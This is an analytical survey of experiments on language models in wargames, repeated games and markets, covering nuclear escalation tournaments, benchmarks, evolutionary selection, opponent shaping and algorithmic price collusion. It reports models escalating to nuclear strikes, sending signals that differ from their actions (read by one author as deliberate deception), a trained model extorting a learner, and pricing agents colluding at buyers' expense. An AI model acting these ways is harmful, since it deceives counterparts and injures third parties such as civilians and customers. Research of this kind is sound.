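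In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-5 came closest to making unprompted threats. Almost half of its public messages argued that attacking was the better move or that it had to strike first. But announcing an attack is a threat only if the agent also says how the other side can avoid it. The game gave agents little reason to add such a condition, because they could demand only restraint from each other.

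## Simulated military crises

In a wargame, players make decisions for the sides in a simulated conflict. They may have dozens of moves to choose from, compared with two in the attack-or-wait game, and a dispute can grow over many turns before anyone attacks.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some justified their moves by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

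In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts, who played in teams, and had language models simulate the teams' responses. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models significantly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crisis had no nuclear options. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both experiments.

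### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal stated what the model intended to do, but its action could differ. Both sides acted at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only afterwards.

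The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, one was a return to pre-crisis positions, and eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the opponent's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions, but the software gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

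Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was accidental.

Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline of their own and could last 40 turns. The other four ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

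| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which the model used tactical nuclear weapons or went higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which the model reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

### Deception and accidents

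When Claude's actions didn't match its signals, they were more often harsher than announced. GPT-5.2's mismatched actions were more often milder, and Gemini's were harsher about as often as they were milder. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but only 27% at middle levels. Payne argues from this that Claude deliberately built trust early and exploited it later.

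Part of this difference may come from how Payne measured it. An action counted as a match if its score was within 50 points of the signal's. Large military exercises score 40 and strikes deep inside the opponent's territory score 90, so a model could announce exercises, carry out strikes and still count as honest. Most neighbouring nuclear actions are more than 50 points apart, so a single step up usually counted as a mismatch.

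Accidents could also make a model look deceptive. On the decisive turn of one game, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident turned its limited nuclear strikes into all-out war, an action of 1,000. Payne presents this game, with its signal of 725 and action of 1,000, as an example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint.

GPT-5.2's other all-out attack was also an accident; the model had chosen a final nuclear warning. Gemini launched the only deliberate one, in a scenario where both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for including accidents in each model's totals, but Payne separates them in the paper's text and in a shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026).

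The same problem probably affects the figures for tactical nuclear use, because an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a strike. Those figures also include threats against cities, which rank above tactical strikes on Payne's scale. A model could therefore count as having used nuclear weapons when it had only threatened to.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the prompts suggested considering doing so. Agents in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma did explain their accidents, but in that game both agents could gain by returning to cooperation. In Payne's games, one side could gain territory only if the other lost it, so either side had less to gain from an explanation.

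### What changed under a deadline

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. In a typical game without a deadline, it went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, but with one it at least threatened cities. It used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one.

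Payne suggests that training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that training. A simpler explanation from game theory is that nobody can retaliate after a known last turn. Every attack-or-wait game with a known end also ended in an attack.

The scenarios with deadlines also had more extreme prompts. One warned that defeat would destroy the country's political system and said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the tournament can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early runs of the first-strike scenario when the deadline wasn't enforced. That would suggest that the deadline itself had an effect, but the paper lists no such runs among the 21 games.

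The number of wins is also too small to support a firm conclusion. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses would divide this unevenly about 6% of the time. The change in its use of nuclear weapons is much less likely to be due to chance, because by the same calculation a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

### Whether threats worked

Payne identified 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. For tactical strikes and higher, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another.

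Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the figures for conditional threats can't establish this because they group opponents that escalated with those that carried on as before. Carrying on can also be compliance. For example, GPT-5.2 once warned that it would respond if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons. An opponent that then held its position would have complied, but Payne's method would count the threat as a failure.

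Measuring the effect of threats would also require a comparison with turns in which nobody made one. A de-escalation rate of 27% after threats would suggest that they helped if opponents de-escalated 15% of the time without being threatened, but the opposite if opponents did so 40% of the time.

Even so, Schelling's theory gives reason to expect many threats to fail under these rules. A side lost territory by conceding and could gain it by escalating. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, and a side that chose it alone could win. So unless the models cared about the destruction itself, the rules lacked the shared disaster that brinkmanship depends on.

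Fearon's models suggest that opponents learn little from words alone when a weak side has reason to make the same threats as a tough one. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them. Claude made 34 and usually backed them up. Opponents noted this difference in their reasoning, but they de-escalated almost as often after GPT-5.2's threats (27%) as after Claude's (29%).

According to Payne, the few successful cases of nuclear deterrence involved models that had already shown they would act. This fits the idea that actions are more convincing than words. But escalation also won territory in these games, so, like mobilisation in Slantchev's model, it could appeal to a player that had no wish to fight to the end.

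### When both sides are credible

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. The evidence comes from the three games in which models played copies of themselves.

| Players | Credibility of each side | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

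Of the three games, only Claude's fits the claim. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, and in 40 turns neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The copies of Gemini had low credibility and were the first to take a nuclear-level action. The games also used different scenarios.

A better explanation is that the effect of credibility depends on what opponents expect a player to do. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, which kept the peace when it played against a copy of itself but encouraged other models to take advantage of it. Claude had a reputation for escalation, which should make opponents yield in chicken but may make them strike first in a security dilemma. More believable threats can therefore make war more likely.

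### What the rules rewarded

No model chose any of the eight concessions in the tournament. The mildest action any of them took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming.

But the rules gave the models nothing in return for a concession. Unlike the sides in Fearon's model, Payne's players had no way to agree on a split that would spare them both the losses from fighting. A player that cared only about the score would never concede. The prompts also discouraged concessions, for example with a warning that a leader who appeared weak would lose allies.

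*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that a game's objectives may cause much of the escalation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis led to nuclear use.

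League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't settle the question. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a menu. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model, changing the objectives and the menu separately.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models may escalate because of their training data. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. A model trained on such texts could learn to treat nuclear escalation as normal. This explanation is plausible, but neither Payne's tournament nor League and Dawson's games tested it.

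A related objection is that the simulation's Cold War details led the models to act out familiar history. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently with the same prompts, and that each kept its style whichever country it led. This is good evidence that the models themselves matter, but the prompts could still have had a strong effect, since the same wording could have made all three models more aggressive.

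Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model also judges the results of players' moves, the judging can itself cause escalation. Payne's software avoided this problem by calculating the results with a fixed formula, but players could not propose anything outside the menu. Wargames with free-form moves need a person or another model to decide what happens.

### Nuclear choices without an opponent

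*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tested many more situations, but without an opponent or a score. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, ran the project with the company Scale AI and wrote 151 scenarios for it. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and some of the wording. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses.

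In 76 of the scenarios, a country had to decide how far to escalate. The model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Across the eight models, the share of responses recommending one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Almost all of these responses recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using them in less than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

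These rates look very different from Payne's headline result that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, but each game gave the players many opportunities to use nuclear weapons. In Payne's tournament, the two sides made 658 choices. The paper reports 28 actions at or above the level of a tactical strike that were followed by another turn, and the final turns could have added at most 42. The models therefore chose a tactical nuclear strike or something more severe in at most about 11% of their choices.

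Some of the gap remains when both projects are measured per choice. At least 41% of the choices in Payne's tournament were nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats. The competitive rules may explain part of the remaining gap, but the two projects also used different menus of actions and mostly different model versions.

Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek V3.2 did this for 42% of prompts. A government that asked such a model only once could be advised to make a nuclear threat that the model might not recommend if asked again.

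Averaged across models, the share of nuclear recommendations varied widely by country, at 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different forces and policies. For example, a quarter of the responses the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show how much of the variation is prejudice.

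The researchers also tested sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. These increases were much smaller than GPT-5.2's change in Payne's tournament, where the more urgent scenarios also had a final turn and a winner.

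Restraint in a crisis didn't always carry over to other nuclear questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. The limited choice of answers may inflate that figure. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

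### The language of the prompt

Jensen and colleagues used only English. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language used could change a model's decision. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Alpha could win at once by destroying Beta in a nuclear attack, and Beta couldn't retaliate. The prompt said Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention morality or civilian deaths.

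In one version, Alpha was losing and could win only by launching. In another, the sides were level. In a third, Alpha was far ahead and could guarantee a win with conventional force alone. Touchent ran every combination of model, version and language 30 times. The table shows how often five of the models launched in English and Japanese.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
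|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The Claude models were more restrained in Japanese, as was Gemini 3.1 Pro when Alpha was winning. Japanese made little difference to GPT-5.2 or to the four models not shown, which launched most of the time in every language. Other languages could make a model less restrained. When Alpha was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English but in all runs in French and Portuguese.

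Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, so differences in wording might explain some of these results. Touchent therefore gave Sonnet the English prompt for the winning version and told it which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Translation can't explain this difference, because the prompts were otherwise identical. But Sonnet had launched in only 40% of runs without any instruction about reasoning, so telling it to reason in English also changed its behaviour.

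Sonnet's explanations often mentioned civilian deaths or moral duty when it reasoned in Japanese. In the English runs where it was winning, it launched in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts link nuclear weapons more closely with human suffering. The experiment can't confirm this. Sonnet also never launched in French when it was winning, so the effect isn't unique to Japanese.

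GPT-5.2's results are harder to reconcile with its behaviour in Payne's tournament. When there was no deadline, it was the most restrained of the three models there and lost every game against the other two. In Touchent's experiment, it launched in all 30 English runs when it was already winning and Beta couldn't strike back. Touchent described an academic game to the model, set the decision in the final round and told it to win. Payne asked it to lead a country through a crisis that might last 40 turns. A company or government that tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's crisis without a deadline would have had little warning of how it would act in Touchent's game.

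## Evolving populations and trained agents

Testing a model once shows how it behaves now, but over time owners may replace agents that do badly, and developers may train agents on the results of past deals. Both processes favour whichever behaviour earns the most, which depends on how the other agents behave.

### One step of selection

Replicator dynamics gives a simple rule for the first process. A strategy's next share of a large population equals its current share times its average score, divided by the population's average score. Suppose half the players use tit-for-tat, half always defect, and randomly matched pairs play ten rounds with the standard payoffs.

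| Player | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against a constant defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 12 |

The population averages 15.75 points, so tit-for-tat's share rises to 0.5 × 19.5/15.75, or about 62%. After another step it is 74%. Tit-for-tat loses every match against a defector 14 to 9, but it spreads because its players each earn 30 points when they play one another.

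Whether tit-for-tat spreads depends on its starting share. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, those players average 9 + 21x points and defectors average 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat therefore grows only if x is above 1/17, or about 6%. In two-round games, defection would spread from any mixed starting point.

### Language models among classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments in which language models chose each of their own moves. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Gemini model and ten classic strategies, for a total of 24 players. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies with better scores gained copies in the next phase. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a short reason for each.

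The prompt included the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% (δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). With the standard payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5, so cooperation was a reasonable choice in the two longer games but not in the shortest. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
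|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% |
| 25% | 87% | 77% |
| 75% | 96% | 2% |

In the shortest games, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o Mini died out by the third phase. The other eight survivors used a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. With nobody left to exploit, the survivors could earn only about 1 point a round from one another.

In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined the two newer models (GPT-4o Mini and Gemini), a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. Each started with four copies, and matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Claude cooperated 63% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o Mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude was the most forgiving of the three but finished with five copies, more than GPT-4o Mini's three and fewer than Gemini's six.

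Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and their method hid small differences. The update rule squared each strategy's relative score, then rounded the result to whole players. A strategy with two copies had to score roughly 12% above the average to gain a third, or 13% below it to lose one. This may explain why the population of newer models never changed when the chance of ending was 25%. They interpret that lack of change as a sign of equilibrium.

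The reasons the two models gave partly explain the difference between them. Two other language models classified a tenth of these reasons. In the shortest games, Gemini referred to the length of the game in 146 of the 148 cases on which the classifiers agreed, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o Mini. In one answer, GPT-4o Mini mentioned the 75% chance of the game ending but still cooperated because it "could foster trust".

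In one rare case, Gemini cooperated in these games after calculating that a match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure was 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such mistakes show that the reasoning produces the decision. The case fits that view, but a stronger test would be to edit a model's reasoning and see whether its move changes.

### Models that write strategies

A model can also write a complete strategy in advance, which lets its owner read and test the strategy before using it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and GPT-4o turned them into code. Claude often refused to write aggressive strategies for a scenario about academics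 sharing findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

They then simulated populations of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every 1,000-round match, a player drew a random strategy written with its attitude. After all the matches, the simulation picked one player to copy, favouring high scorers, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until every player had the same attitude. If attitudes made no difference, each one's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

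Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over. Each range covers three styles of prompt: a direct request, a request followed by self-criticism and rewriting, and a real-world scenario without game-theory terms. In the noisy games, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noisy | Two-thirds aggressive at start | Two-thirds aggressive, noisy |
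|---|---|---|---|---|
| If attitudes made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |

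Without noise, aggression always did worse than chance. From an equal start, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of newer model and prompt, and the neutral attitude in the other two. This difference hardly matters, because neutral and cooperative strategies mostly cooperated with each other.

When the types of player started in equal numbers, noise helped the aggressive ones in every case. Willis and colleagues suggest that with noise, a deliberate defection can pass for an accident, which makes opponents less sure whether to retaliate. The highest figure, 77%, came from a population that was two-thirds aggressive at the start.

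The number of takeovers also doesn't show how bad they were. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 23%. But the rewritten aggressive strategies had become better competitors partly by cooperating more, and they earned 2.43 points a round against one another, compared with 1 point for the originals.

A low takeover rate can also mean that a model is bad at writing aggressive strategies. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested models from four Chinese developers. With the direct request, an equal start and no noise, aggressive takeovers ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated, and opponents punished them so heavily that they earned less than half as much as Qwen's cooperative strategies. A later version could be more dangerous if its aggressive strategies defected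 more selectively.

In the second study, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the code for every strategy. In the May study, each developer's own model had written the code, so some differences between developers may have come from coding skill. The choice of coder affected some results. Among the Chinese models, the cooperative attitude was the most common winner in 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 of 12 when a different model wrote the code.

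### Rivalry between teams

According to one theory of human cooperation, people cooperate even with strangers because our ancestors both met repeatedly and competed in groups. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether this combination also makes language models more cooperative. Six copies of a small model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma under three sets of rules:

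- **Repeated play:** every agent played every other and tried to get the highest personal score.
- **Rivalry:** two teams of three competed for the highest team score, and agents played only against the other team.
- **Both:** every agent played every other, including its teammates, and tried to get the highest team and personal scores.

| Model | Repeated play | Rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
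| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most when Tonini and Galke combined repeated play with rivalry between teams. They found that most of the increase came from the 6 of 15 matches that were between teammates under the combined rules. Points given to a teammate still count towards the team's total, so an agent that cares about that total has a new reason to cooperate, and for that agent these matches are no longer prisoner's dilemmas.

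Opening moves are more informative, because the prompt hid the opponent's team in the first round. Qwen3 opened with cooperation 39% of the time under the combined rules and Phi-4 43%, against less than 30% under either of the other rules. But an agent could reasonably cooperate because its unknown opponent might be a teammate. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to keep the stated goal the same and compare only matches between rival teams.

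### Why independent learners end up defecting

In all these tournaments, the models stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning changes an agent by making it more likely to repeat moves that earned more reward. Suppose two learners each cooperate half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Against such an opponent, cooperation earns 1.5 points on average and defection earns 3, so both learn to defect more. Once each cooperates only one time in ten, cooperation earns 0.3 and defection 1.4, so they keep moving towards defection.

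Cooperation could be worthwhile if the opponent reciprocated, but neither learner starts out reciprocating, and both have usually stopped cooperating before they learn to reciprocate. Each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings and does not account for how its own defections teach the other to defect.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained small neural networks to account for this effect. Each "learning-aware" agent played a series of games against an opponent that learned between games. The agent could see the whole series and was trained to maximize its total score across them, so it could learn to give up points early if this taught the opponent to cooperate later.

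These agents discovered extortion when playing against ordinary learners. When two extortioners then trained against each other, both learned to cooperate, because an extortion strategy rewards its opponent for cooperating more.

Cooperation also depended on the mix of training partners. Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another when they also trained with ordinary learners, even if they had all started as constant defectors. In groups of only learning-aware agents, constant defection persisted. Meulemans and colleagues explain that these agents could no longer watch others learn, so they had no evidence that cooperating would change anyone's behaviour. Training sophisticated agents only against one another may therefore fail to produce cooperation.

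Looking further ahead can make agents do worse. An older algorithm, LOLA, predicts how the opponent's next updates will depend on the agent's own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but when they looked many updates ahead, they tried to extort each other and both scored poorly.

### Language models that steer a learner

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model. Two copies that learned independently ended up defecting against each other and earning 1 point each per round. The researchers then trained one copy over longer periods, so that it could learn how its moves affected the other's training. By the end, this "shaper" earned 3.96 points per round and the ordinary learner earned 0.10.

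The learner would have earned about ten times as much by always defecting. It may have kept cooperating because it had almost stopped trying defection, so its training contained little evidence that defecting would earn more. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Showing an ordinary learner more of the history didn't have the same effect.

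The same method could also help the learner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation, every run ended in cooperation, and the learner averaged 2.86 points instead of 1. In a stag hunt, adding a shaper raised both players' average scores from 1.30 to 3.96.

A company that regularly retrains its purchasing agent on recent deals could be vulnerable to this kind of steering. A supplier could offer good terms until the agent had learned to accept its offers, then slowly make the terms worse. The company could protect itself by testing whether each new version of the agent still refuses to deal with a supplier that offers nothing in return.

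Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which answered with single-letter moves. Their main experiments didn't have two shapers play each other, so they don't show whether language models would move from extortion to cooperation, as the agents in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments did.

### When users copy what works

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a more market-like setting with 512 users. Each user chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and asked it for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. The strategies played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared scores with a random peer and could copy that peer's model and attitude. The simulation repeated this process 2,000 times.

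The games were a public goods game, one in which at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and one in which players harvested a resource that could run out. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the lowest possible group total to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
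|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues explain that, by chance, some small groups consist entirely of group-minded users. These groups do very well, so others copy their members. Incentives also differ with group size. In the public goods game, where contributions double, a contributor gets back half of what it put in when there are 4 players, but only 3% when there are 64. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular free-rider.

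Selfishness spread even though users had only a slight preference for better results. A user copied a peer 52.5% of the time when the peer's score was higher by a tenth of the possible range, and 47.5% of the time when it was lower by the same amount. Small advantages can therefore add up over many comparisons.

In *CoopEval*, selection raised average payoffs once repeated play, mediators or contracts made cooperation worthwhile. If users switch to whatever scores best, cooperation could therefore spread among agents that deal repeatedly in pairs, while free-riding could spread among large groups of anonymous agents. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants using the same online service. Each gains by sending more requests, but if all of them do, the service slows down for everyone.

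Real users would probably switch less readily than simulated ones. They often can't see how well other people's agents are doing, and brand loyalty or the difficulty of switching may keep them using a worse one. Developers could also train new agents to exploit the current leader, a possibility that neither this simulation nor *CoopEval*'s includes.

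## AI agents in markets and in use

In most of the games so far, cooperation helped the players and affected nobody else. In a market, two shops that cooperate by not undercutting each other escape a prisoner's dilemma and both earn more, but their customers pay higher prices. Economists call this collusion. Most countries ban explicit agreements to fix prices, but the law generally doesn't cover rivals who keep prices high without an agreement. Pricing software could make this second kind of collusion more common.

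### What sellers gain and buyers lose

Suppose two growers sell strawberries at the same weekly market. Each crate sells for $15, minus $1 for every hundred crates on offer, and growing the strawberries costs nothing. Each grower brings either 375 or 500 crates. The table shows their weekly income to the nearest dollar.

| | B brings 375 | B brings 500 |
|---|---|---|
| **A brings 375** | A gets $2,813, B gets $2,813 | A gets $2,344, B gets $3,125 |
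| **A brings 500** | A gets $3,125, B gets $2,344 | A gets $2,500, B gets $2,500 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which holding back is the cooperative move. A crate costs $7.50 if both growers hold back and $5 if both bring 500 crates.

A grower who breaks the arrangement gains about $312 that week. If the other grower responds by bringing 500 crates every week from then on, the one who cheated loses about $312 in each of those weeks. Grim trigger can therefore sustain the high price when δ is at least 0.5, as in the standard game.

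Buyers lose about $2,190 a week, far more than the $625 the two growers gain between them. The buyers pay $2.50 extra for each of 750 crates, and they go without another 250 that they would have bought at $5.

### Programs that keep prices high

Simple learning programs can reach such arrangements without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), programs set prices in a simulated market and learned from the profits. They started with no knowledge of the market and had data only on recent prices. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high level.

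This seems to conflict with the previous section, where independent learners ended up defecting. One likely reason is that Calvano's programs kept trying random prices for a very long time, which gave them more chances to learn that a price cut brings retaliation. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would take centuries at one price a day.

Language models don't need that long to arrive at high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The prompts asked for long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but prices soon rose above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt warned against undermining profitability than when it pointed out that lower prices sell more units. The agents' written plans suggested that they avoided price cuts partly to prevent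 a price war. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the finding about wording suggests that an owner's harmless-looking prompt can lead to collusion.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, in which players choose quantities and the total determines the price. The two-player version has the same payoffs as the growers' market, although in the paper's game the agents paid the price, and larger quantities raised it.

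In the growers' terms, both agents began by bringing 500 crates. One cut its quantity to 400 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had settled on 375. When the researchers had the opponent jump to about 560, the agent returned to 500. It went back to 375 once the opponent cut its quantity sharply. Cooperation broke down near the end of the game, and in the last round the agent chose the quantity that earned it the most.

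Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate and that concern for fairness is central to their reasoning. The prompts make this hard to accept. The one cooperative prompt they print, for a related game about sharing a resource, tells the agent that everyone gains from low bids and instructs it to signal its intentions, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. When agents were told only to seek the highest total over many rounds, they changed their quantities slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When they were told to seek the highest profit in the current round, they reached the Nash equilibrium.

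The agents also behaved erratically in larger groups when they could see only the total quantity. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models care about fairness, because the total is all a player needs to calculate its own payoff. But the agents didn't know how many opponents they had, so they couldn't work out a cooperative share. Missing information explains the result at least as well.

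### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. No public list showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent changes and faster reactions to rivals.

A station might buy the software when its business was already changing, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from adoption across its whole brand, because a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions at a single station.

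After stations adopted the software, margins rose by about 9% on average at those with local competitors and did not rise at those without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it and did not change when only one did. If the software had only helped stations judge demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The increase took about a year to appear, which would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other.

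These percentages apply to the margin, which is a small part of the price at the pump. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents to the price of each litre.

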